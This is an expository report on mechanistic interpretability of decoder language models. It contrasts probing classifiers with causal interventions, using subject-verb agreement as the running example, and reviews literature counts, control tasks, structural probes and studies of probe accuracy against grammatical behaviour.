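# Mechanistic interpretability of causal language models and the role of probing

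## Decoder language models, and the difference between encoding and use

A decoder language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen are examples. Anyone with a copy of such a model can inspect every number inside it, but those numbers alone rarely show why one token scored higher than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Probing is an older and more modest technique, in which a researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to recover some property of the text from the network's internal numbers, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Probes often succeed,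 but it is harder to tell how much a successful probe explains, because a model can contain information that its output does not depend on.

### From text to next-token scores

A decoder model treats the probability of a text as a product of predictions, one for each token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start from this formula:

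P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

To compute one of these factors, the model first looks up a vector for each token. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position, a running list of numbers to which every later part of the network adds. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. A typical layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP layer:

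x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Any vector that the network computes along the way, for one token of one input, is an activation.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At position i, a head's output is a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it:

head output at i = Σ aᵢⱼ · xⱼW, for all j ≤ i

The weights aᵢⱼ add up to one and depend on how well the vector at i matches the vector at j, using a comparison learned in training. The matrix W determines which part of xⱼ the head copies, and in what form. Elhage and colleagues point out that separate sets of parameters determine where information comes from and what gets moved. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes one number from the vector there, then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

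After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so researchers who study a choice between two words often measure this difference.

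The condition j ≤ i in the attention formula makes the model a decoder. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka illustrates it in *causal attention* with the text "the cat sat". The vector at "cat" can use "the" but not "sat", because "sat" is the word the model has to predict there. The model enforces this with a mask that sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Bidirectional models such as BERT have no such mask. They learn by filling in blanked-out words and represent each word using the words on both sides.

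Left-to-right models are also called causal language models, as in Hugging Face's programming guide *Causal language modeling*. "Causal" there means only that no position depends on a later one. But "causal method" generally refers to a method that intervenes on a model or its inputs, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). From here on, this report uses "decoder model" for a model that predicts left to right, and "causal" for cause and effect.

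### The author and the senators

Agreement between subject and verb makes a good test case, because the right answer is clear and the relevant fact is a single bit. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this pair:

- The **author** near the senators → **is**
- The **authors** near the senators → **are**

It is a minimal pair: the two inputs differ only in the number of the subject. "Senators" is a distractor, plural in both.

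A decoder model predicts the verb from the vector at "senators", the last position. That vector begins as the embedding of a plural noun and contains no information about "author", which is three words back. At least one attention head therefore has to bring the subject's number forward, either directly or through the positions of "near" and "the". Arora and colleagues call the residual stream an information bottleneck because any part of the input that affects the output has to be present in some position's stream at every layer.

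The task is easier for BERT because its input includes the words after the blank, which may reveal the verb's number ("… a good writer"), and its vector at "author" can contain information from the rest of the sentence. In a decoder model, the vector at "author" is the same whatever follows, which is convenient for experimenters. If activations at "senators" differ between the two sentences, the difference must have come from the one word that changed, through attention.

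In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced part of how Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used pairs of similar sentences in which a relative clause separates subject and verb, swapped activations between the runs on each pair, and measured the logit difference. They found that one attention head in layer 13 writes the subject's number into the last position. A neuron in the MLP layer that follows takes a positive value when the subject is plural, which raises the scores of "are" and "were", and a negative value when it is singular, which raises those of "is" and "has". The paper covers only Gemma models and two languages, English and Spanish. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studies agreement in five model families, with verb forms from 33 languages.

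### Three families of method, and what an intervention adds

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, sorts the methods into behavioural, probing and mechanistic. It takes this scheme from Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

A behavioural study examines only the model's output. For the running pair, it checks that "is" gets a higher probability than "are" after "The author near the senators", and that the order reverses after "The authors near the senators". A probing study trains a classifier on activations, such as those at "senators" in a middle layer, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. A mechanistic study examines the model's components, such as heads, neurons or whole circuits, and intervenes on them where possible. In practice, studies combine these approaches. *Shared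 Circuits for Shared Grammar*, for example, first uses a behavioural test to discard every item on which the model gets the verb wrong, then looks for the circuit.

Whether a study observes or intervenes is a separate matter. Someone who plots which words a head attends to is looking at a mechanism but has changed nothing. To intervene is to alter an activation in the middle of a run, let the rest of the network carry on from there, and compare the output with that of the undisturbed run. Mueller and colleagues express the comparison as an indirect effect:

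IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is some measure of the output, and z is the activation being changed. Its value is z₁ in the ordinary run, and "do" means that the experimenter has set it to z₂. Suppose m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", x is the sentence with "author", and z is the vector at "senators" halfway through the network. If m is −3 in the ordinary run and +2 when z is set to its value from the "authors" sentence, the indirect effect is −5, and the model's preference has switched from "is" to "are".

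Researchers disagree about whether a study has to intervene to count as mechanistic. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe four uses of the word: research into causal mechanisms inside a network, any research on a network's internals, the output of one research community, and interpretability research as a whole. Graichen and colleagues use the word broadly, while *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves it for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable.

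### Encoding and use

An activation **encodes** a property if a classifier can recover the property from it. The model **uses** that encoding if changing the encoding changes the output in the expected way.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, a study of BERT, draw the same line between an encoding that the model relies on, which they call functional, and a spurious one that only the probe picks up. They measure encoding as a drop in uncertainty:

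I(R → N) = H(N) − H(N | R)

N is the grammatical number, R is the activation, and each H is the lowest average uncertainty that any classifier from a chosen family can reach. If singular and plural are equally common, H(N) is one bit, and a perfect probe recovers all of it.

Whether a property counts as encoded depends on the chosen family of classifiers. With no limit on the classifier, almost every property of the sentence counts as encoded, because (under a weak assumption) the activations hold as much information as the sentence itself. Many researchers therefore prefer linear classifiers, which make a positive result more informative but can miss a property that is encoded nonlinearly. Lasri and colleagues call extractability a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. That seems right, provided that the failure of a linear probe isn't taken to show that the information is absent.

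A model that puts "are" after "The authors near the senators" could simply be agreeing with the nearest noun. If it also puts "is" after "The author near the senators", it isn't following that rule, because the nearest noun is still plural. But it could be agreeing with the first noun rather than with the grammatical subject, since both rules give the correct verb in these two sentences. More test sentences can narrow down the rule, but they can't show which heads and neurons carry it out.

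If a probe at "senators" identifies the subject's number every time, the number has reached that position, but it may be there for another purpose, such as choosing between "his" and "their" later in the sentence. Or a head may have copied the identity of the word "author" as a clue to the topic, which would also carry the word's number. The verb could still depend on a second copy of the number elsewhere in the same vector. This is plausible because Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on separate subspaces for the number of nouns and the number of verbs.

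In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 models and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' own accuracy on minimal pairs. Across the whole benchmark, probe accuracy did not significantly predict model accuracy. For some of the hardest items, they also checked whether the probe had found the one grammatical link that mattered, such as the link from subject to verb. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40 to 60 percent of the time. These results are correlational, so they don't prove that any given model ignores the structure its activations encode, but they do show that probe accuracy is a poor proxy for grammatical behaviour.

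Showing that a model uses the information it encodes requires an intervention. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny models, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the directions found by the depth probe barely changed the models' accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one point. The researchers also trained the same architecture on artificial subject-verb agreement sentences with up to three distractor phrases. When they cut the link from verb to subject, accuracy fell to chance in three of four runs.

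When Sharma and colleagues instead intervened on the inputs to the attention computation, the depth and distance directions did affect where attention went. A deletion that has no effect at one point in the network is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the information anywhere.

Some larger models show similar gaps. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied how a Gemma model represents a concept from behavioural economics, whether someone has already cashed out an earlier gain or loss. A linear probe could decode the concept, but pushing activations along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the model's risk choices. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied relations between a concept and its parent category. Two Llama models did fairly well on both decoding and control, while Qwen3 14B often showed reasonable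 decoding but little control. Researchers therefore have to check for the gap in each model.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations of the objects changed the predicted count, even though probes could recover little about the count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but swapping had no effect.

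The definition of use includes the phrase "in the expected way" because a change in output alone is weak evidence. If a researcher erases half the residual stream and the model gets the verb wrong, that shows little more than damage. A better test is to predict the direction of the change. Making the encoding plural, for example, should make "are" more likely relative to "is" while leaving unrelated words roughly unchanged. Ferrando and Costa-jussà came close to this ideal. They took the direction along which the output of Gemma's layer-13 head varied with subject number in English. Adding it during Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the predicted verb plural, and subtracting it turned plural verbs singular. Top-ranked words other than verbs mostly stayed the same.

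Even when researchers know that a model uses an encoding, they may not know what each part of the model does with it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. In Gemma, the head and the neuron are both causally relevant because each affects the verb, but the head delivers the grammatical number and the neuron converts it into scores for verb forms. Measuring their effects on the output isn't enough to distinguish these roles. The measured effect may not even match the size of a component's ordinary contribution, because when researchers remove an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs.

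## Which methods the published studies used

Probes and interventions support different claims, so it matters which of them a body of research relies on. *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review of research on syntax by Graichen and colleagues, provides the fullest count. It covers 337 papers and 3,074 individual results, with a cut-off date of 31 July 2025.

### How the review sorted 337 papers

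Graichen and colleagues found papers in three ways, including a keyword search in English, so they probably missed some work published in other languages. For each paper they recorded the models, languages, grammatical phenomena, method and outcome. They used the AI tools NotebookLM and ChatGPT to help fill in four of the fields. They then checked the type of model and the phenomena by hand for every paper. They checked the method names in a random sample of 50 papers and estimated the accuracy at 93 percent.

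The review also assigns each paper to one of its three families: behavioural, probing or mechanistic. A mechanistic paper may also contain behavioural tests or probes, so a paper that trains a probe and then patches activations counts as mechanistic.

Most of the papers are about bidirectional models. The review gives the shares, from which the approximate numbers of papers follow:

| Models tested | Share of papers | Approximate number |
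|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional only | 59% | 199 |
| Decoder only | 28% | 94 |
| Both | 13% | 44 |

BERT accounts for much of this imbalance. It supplies 30 percent of the results, or 58 percent with its variants. The research is similarly concentrated on English, the only language tested in 69 percent of the papers. The two types of model also differ in size. On BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs, the only models in the review with more than a billion parameters and more than 30 billion tokens of training data are decoder models. Comparing the two types in this literature therefore often means comparing small models with large ones, and earlier research with later research.

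The 140 papers in the mechanistic family use more than 80 differently named methods. Graichen and colleagues tried to combine their findings but gave up because splitting the papers by method and phenomenon left groups that were too small and too varied to compare. Instead, they recorded whether each paper reported evidence of syntactic knowledge.

Only 19 percent of the methods are interventional. The other 81 percent are purely observational, a share the review describes as too high. These figures come from a passage about the whole field, including behavioural and probing work, so the 19 percent is best read as a share of the entire literature. If it counts papers, about 64 of the 337 use interventions. Purely behavioural and purely probing studies do not change activations, so nearly all of those 64 would be mechanistic, and they would make up a little under half of the mechanistic papers.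 If the 19 percent covers only mechanistic papers, about 27 of them use interventions. On either reading, more than half of the papers called mechanistic observe the model's internals without changing them.

### Why decoder models seem to have so few probing studies

The review found almost no probing studies of decoder models, yet probing and behavioural tests were the two most frequent techniques in the mechanistic papers.

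Graichen and colleagues suspect that timing affected which methods were used to study decoder models. They argue that most of these studies date from 2024 and 2025, when probing had already lost favour, possibly because researchers had become more aware of its limits. Mueller and colleagues write that probing spread with transformers in the late 2010s, but that it lacked consistent baselines and researchers often didn't test its claims causally. Graichen and colleagues also point to a sharp fall in probing after an influential critique appeared in 2022. Their review includes 27 probing studies of bidirectional models from that year and 11 from 2023.

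Probing studies of bidirectional models fell from roughly half of the papers on the review's published list in 2022 to a fifth in 2023, while the total number of papers barely changed (about 53 in 2022 and about 56 in 2023). The cause is less clear. Both figures cover bidirectional models only, so they would have dropped even if nobody had turned against probing, as long as enough researchers were leaving BERT for decoder models. That move was already under way. Ferrando and colleagues note that earlier surveys of interpretability had concentrated on models like BERT, and that the success of decoder models then prompted new kinds of analysis. Because the models and the methods changed together, we can't tell from two yearly totals how much each change contributed to the fall.

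Timing also can't account for every decoder study. The list has about 40 papers from 2024 and 36 from 2025, and at least three of these name BERT as their subject in the title. About 94 papers in the review test decoder models only. Even if nearly all of the recent papers were among them, at least 15 or so would have to be from 2023 or earlier, and probing was common in most of those earlier years. If timing were the whole explanation, these older papers should include a fair number of stand-alone probing studies. Perhaps they include a few, since "almost absent" doesn't mean none. But the gap may also exist because decoder models are easy to test behaviourally. They give a probability for the next word directly, so a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" to see which the model prefers.

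The review's coding rule also affects which papers count as probing. Suppose one team trains a probe for subject number on BERT and stops there, while another trains the same probe on Llama and then ablates the attention heads that seem to supply that information. The review counts the first paper as probing and the second as mechanistic, although both contain the same probe. If researchers became more likely to add a second step, the probing category would shrink even if they trained just as many probes. If they added that step more often for decoder models, probing would seem to be missing from studies of those models.

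So the near-absence is partly a result of the categories. Papers that offer only a probe have declined, but the review notes that many mechanistic studies have a probing component. Counting every paper that contains a probe would better measure how common the technique is. The review has 147 of these, including the probing family and the mechanistic papers that also use a probe. They make up 44 percent of all the papers, slightly more than the whole mechanistic family.

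The 2024 and 2025 papers in the list use varied methods. They include Ferrando and Costa-jussà's intervention study of Gemma 2B, *CausalGym*, and Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of probes with behavioural tests, which involves no intervention. That comparison shows that researchers still use probes, although here they used them to test probing itself.

The choice of method also depends on the phenomenon. Probing is the main method in studies of parts of speech and of dependency structure (which word depends on which), because these are easy to set up as classification tasks and plenty of ordinary text is already labelled for them. Studies of negation and coreference (which earlier phrase a pronoun refers to) mainly use behavioural tests. Probing could therefore have declined partly because researchers' questions about syntax changed, since parts of speech were among the first things they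 probed for.

### Success rates and publication bias

Of the 147 studies that used a probe, 85 percent recovered syntactic information from the model. Of the 140 mechanistic papers, 79 percent found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. The two groups overlap, so these results are not independent.

Both rates probably overestimate how often such experiments succeed. A failed probe is hard to publish, because the classifier may simply have been too weak or the training set too small. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may have raised the probing figure. They still conclude that the models encode a non-trivial amount of syntax, which seems safe because the models also do well on behavioural tests. The mechanistic figure has another weakness, because it records what each paper's authors concluded regardless of how strong their method was, so a paper that plots attention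 weights and one that ablates heads can both count as clear evidence.

Probing studies recover syntactic information at about the same rate whatever the phenomenon, while behavioural accuracy varies a lot. For example, models are better at agreement than at negation. If successful probing reflected how well a model handles a construction, the two should rise and fall together. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further support for the view that a successful probe is not a reliable measure of the quality of the information it finds or of the model's use of it.

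Publication bias may distort the counts of methods as well. A team whose probe works but whose intervention has no effect can leave out the intervention and publish a probing paper, or publish nothing. Either choice would make combining the two methods appear to succeed more often than it does. Nobody can tell from published papers how often this happens.

### Counts from other subjects

A count of syntax papers can't show how common probing is in research on factual knowledge, arithmetic or deception. Syntax is unusual in having decades of annotated text and ready-made minimal pairs, which make both probing and behavioural testing easy. In other areas, researchers may instead want a probe to detect something while the model is running. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the examples of probes for harmful content and deceptive reasoning. Such a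 probe can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe detects.

Wider counts of papers don't show a general decline in probing. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) analysed 2,009 interpretability papers on all subjects and found that, within natural language processing, the shares of the different approaches were generally stable over time. Probing made up 64 percent of the papers from neuroscience. The analysis dates from July 2024, so it misses most of the recent work on decoder models, but it covers 2022 and 2023, when the syntax review recorded a steep fall in probing. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) described probes as among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability.

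These works draw the boundary between probing and mechanistic interpretability differently. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* treats them as separate approaches, though a method can belong to both. It describes a probing study as one that chooses a property in advance and tests whether the activations contain it, and a mechanistic study as one that starts from the components and tries to determine what they do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) counts probing as mechanistic despite probing's different background. Under this second definition, the same studies will appear to include more mechanistic work and less probing.

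The closest comparison to the syntax review is a survey from July 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026). It is broader, taking in meaning and multilingual models as well as grammar, and it has a year of later work to draw on. Its list of representative papers has 102 entries, one of them a duplicate:

| Heading in the survey's list | Entries |
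|---|---|
| Neuron analysis | 30 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 22 |
| Probing | 16 |
| Activation patching | 9 |
| Circuit discovery | 9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 8 |
| Benchmarks | 8 |

Vocabulary projection converts a middle layer's activations directly into scores for words, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, are second in this list with 22 entries, a sign of how quickly the technique has spread.

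The survey's entries were selected to illustrate the field, so 16 out of 102 is not an estimate of how common probing is. Its headings are also loose. It lists *Decoding Probing* under neuron analysis, and under probing it lists a 2018 study of agreement that, according to Mueller and colleagues, used gradients from a trained probe to modify the network's activations. That study would probably count as mechanistic under the syntax review's definitions. The survey's abstract names probing as a core approach, but its table of core methods has no row for it. The survey does include probing in its worked example on agreement, where probes and sparse autoencoders supply candidate features for grammatical number, and circuit discovery then tests whether those features form a pathway that still works when the words change.

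*Unboxing the Black Box* searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The syntax review has 140 mechanistic papers on syntax alone. Such databases miss many preprints, but a gap that large suggests that much of the work the review calls mechanistic was not called that when it appeared. The label has since become far more common. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times the earlier level.

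## Probing: reading information from activations

Probing studies differ in the property they look for, but the basic procedure rarely changes. For the sentences about the author and the senators, it goes like this:

1. Write a few thousand sentences of the same form, half with a singular subject and half with a plural one, using many different nouns.
2. Run the model on each sentence and save the activation at one layer and one position, such as layer 12 at "senators". Each sentence yields one vector, h.
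3. Label each vector with the number of the subject.
4. Fit a linear classifier to most of the vectors, leaving the language model's own weights as they are.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the remaining vectors.
6. Repeat at every other layer, with a new classifier each time.

For a property with two values, the classifier computes

p(plural | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

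The vector w holds one weight for each coordinate of the activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until the correct labels get high probabilities. The probe predicts "plural" whenever w · h + b is above zero, so its prediction depends only on the activation's component along the direction w. A property with more than two values, such as part of speech, needs one set of weights per value.

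The held-out test in step 5 is essential. An activation can have thousands of coordinates, and with fewer training sentences than coordinates, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. The held-out sentences should also contain new nouns. Otherwise the probe could memorize that "author" is singular and "chefs" is plural without finding anything that singular nouns have in common.

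Some researchers skip the fitting and subtract one average activation from another. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, did this for 25 decoder models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They took the average final-layer activation for grammatical sentences, subtracted the average for ungrammatical ones, and used the resulting direction to classify new sentences. They also built null probes from the same sentences with shuffled labels, and counted a probe as successful only if it beat the null by a significant margin of at least 5 percent. To choose that margin, they probed the word just before each error, where the good and bad sentences don't yet differ in grammaticality, and found that probes there stayed within 3 percent of the null. The grammaticality direction carried over to many constructions they had not used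 to compute it, and to some extent to other languages.

### Probing for a whole parse tree

A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" and "was" are one link apart in the tree, although five words stand between them. "Store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it.

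Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether activations reproduce these distances. Their probe is a matrix B that maps each word's activation into a new space, where the squared distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training looks for the B that brings these distances closest to the distances in trees from an annotated corpus:

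minimise Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j) |

The outer sum runs over sentences, and n is the number of words in each. To recover a tree for a new sentence, the researchers connect all its words with the smallest total distance, then count how many links match the annotated tree.

The best layer of BERT-large got 82.5 percent of the links right. English trees are fairly predictable, so linking every word to the next one gets 48.9 percent. A network whose context-mixing layer had random weights reached 59.8 percent, so the gain from BERT's training is roughly 23 points. Using a matrix that maps the activations down to 64 or 128 dimensions worked as well as keeping all 1,024, so the tree information seems to take up a small part of the space.

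In a decoder model, unlike in BERT, the vector at "chef" cannot reflect the later word "was", so any information linking the two words must come from the vector at "was". Structural probes still work on decoder models. When Agarwal and colleagues trained them on every layer, the probes usually performed best on a layer in the first half of the network.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used structural probes to look for structure that the training trees don't contain. They compared questions such as these in 13 decoder models with 1 to 27 billion parameters:

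- What did she see **him eat**?
- What did she expect **him** to **eat**?
- What did she think **he ate**?

The two words in bold are one link apart in all three trees, so a probe that had only learned to reproduce the trees should place them equally far apart. But in most layers of all 13 models, the distance was shorter in the third question than in the first, and longer in the second. Chen and Chin connect this to a theory in which clauses divide into units called phases. The word forms also differ ("him eat", "he ate"), which could affect the distances, so they kept the words the same and swapped in the activation of a different main verb, such as "think" for "expect". The predicted pattern of changes appeared in 8 of the 13 models, so support for their explanation is more mixed than for the distances themselves. They leave open whether the models' output depends on any of this.

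Chen and Chin report the share of layers at which an effect holds. Reporting only the best of dozens of layers is common, but it is likely to exaggerate the effect.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the activations contain or how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using a control task to separate the two. They studied ELMo, a language model from before BERT, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "run" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

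selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the arbitrary one. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, the probe with a hidden layer was more accurate on arbitrary labels (93.0 percent) than on real ones (92.3 percent). Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity for parts of speech to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe at the time, did not reliably help.

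Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear part-of-speech probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that a probe can use it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

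Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't look like natural language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. They also favour the most powerful probe, since a weak one underestimates how much information the activations hold. That is reasonable if the goal is to measure information, but a researcher who wants to know what a later layer could easily read has more reason to keep the probe simple. As a compromise, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the length of the shortest code that would transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs great effort to reach high accuracy then gets a poor score. *Model Internals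 Speak Volumes* (2026) still finds no consensus on how complex a probe should be, and reports results for both linear probes and probes with hidden layers.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a short review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. The running example has this problem because the probe always reads the activation at "senators", so a random label for that word would never vary. A better control would give each subject noun an arbitrary label, to check whether the probe is recognising individual nouns.

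Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcuts they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

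### Correlated and unused properties

Even a highly selective probe may be reading something other than the property its designer intended. Suppose every training sentence with a singular subject has a plural distractor noun, and vice versa. A probe at the distractor can then predict the subject's number perfectly by reading the distractor's number and reversing it. Held-out sentences with the same pattern won't expose the error. Including all four combinations of subject and distractor number solves the problem. This is easy for agreement but much harder for properties like grammaticality, since ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable and odd. Li and Kim tested their probes on sentences that differ in plausibility, factual truth or vividness, and concluded that such differences could not fully explain the separation.

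A more basic objection is that probing doesn't test whether the model uses the recovered information in its own predictions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a property could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property with accuracy well above chance, even when it varied randomly. Smaller networks retained less of it while doing the main task equally well. This suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information they don't need, and today's decoder models have far more capacity than the networks in that study.

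Belinkov adds that a probe can only find properties that somebody thought to label. If a model divides nouns into classes that no linguist has named, a probe for grammatical number will not reveal them.

A model with only two coordinates is enough to show how a perfect probe can find something that the output ignores. Let both coordinates of the activation (h₁, h₂) be +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, and let the output depend only on the first:

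logit of "are" − logit of "is" = 3h₁ + 0h₂

Now train a probe on h₂ alone. It learns to predict "plural" when h₂ is positive, and it is right every time.

| Activation (h₁, h₂) | Probe on h₂ | Logit difference | Model's verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1), ordinary plural | plural | +3 | are |
| (−1, −1), ordinary singular | singular | −3 | is |
| (+1, −1), second coordinate changed | singular | +3 | are |
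| (−1, +1), first coordinate changed | plural | −3 | is |

In the third row, changing the second coordinate reverses the probe's prediction but not the verb. In the fourth row, changing the first coordinate reverses only the verb.

A control task would not reveal the problem. The coordinates don't encode which noun is the subject, so with many nouns and arbitrary labels the probe would get about half right. Its selectivity would be around 50 points, the maximum for a property with two equally common values. More text wouldn't help either, because the two coordinates agree in every ordinary sentence. For the same reason, standard fitting methods would split the weight evenly between them if a probe were trained on both, which complicates using the probe's weights to intervene.

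### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy in 32 models

If models rely on the structure that probes find, one might expect models with more accurate probes to be better at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 were decoder models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma.

They trained three kinds of syntax probe on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly newspaper text. The structural probe and the orthogonal structural probe fit the same distances, but the orthogonal one may only rotate the activations and rescale each axis. The third, the head-word probe, identifies the word on which each word depends, so it also has to get the direction of the link right. For each model, the researchers chose the layer whose probe scored best on the treebank and applied that probe to new sentences.

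A model could also score well on both measures because its activations are better in general. To check for this, they trained a control probe on a task that involves no syntax, predicting how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech so that the control couldn't pick up grammatical categories.

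The measure of grammatical ability was accuracy on BLiMP, which consists of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, covering 13 areas of English grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The researchers then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score + error

| Syntax probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
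|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that models scoring 10 points higher on the structural probe tended to score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP accuracy. The probe accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation between models, and a slope that large could easily arise by chance. Adding the control probe to the equation reduced the slope to 0.109.

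Results for separate areas of grammar were no better. For subject-verb agreement, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative. Two of the three syntax probes were significantly related to accuracy on the agreement of words like "himself" and "herself", but none was significantly related to accuracy in any other area. The control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, even though its GloVe task has no obvious connection to them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into isolated correlations.

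They also looked at individual sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", choosing between "aggravate" and "aggravates" depends on the link from "prints" to the verb. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, two on agreement and two on questions like "what did she see", they checked whether the structural probe recovered the critical link and whether the model got the pair right. For most models in three of the four sets, these two results matched 40 to 60 percent of the time, as mentioned earlier, compared with 50 percent for two unrelated coin flips.

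A low match rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe found the link in every sentence and the model got half the pairs right, the match rate would be 50 percent. The model might still be using the link in every sentence and failing for another reason, such as a strong influence from the nearby noun. Comparing probe scores on sentences the model got right with scores on those it got wrong avoids part of this problem. Only 8 of the 67 sets showed significantly higher scores on the correct sentences for at least five models.

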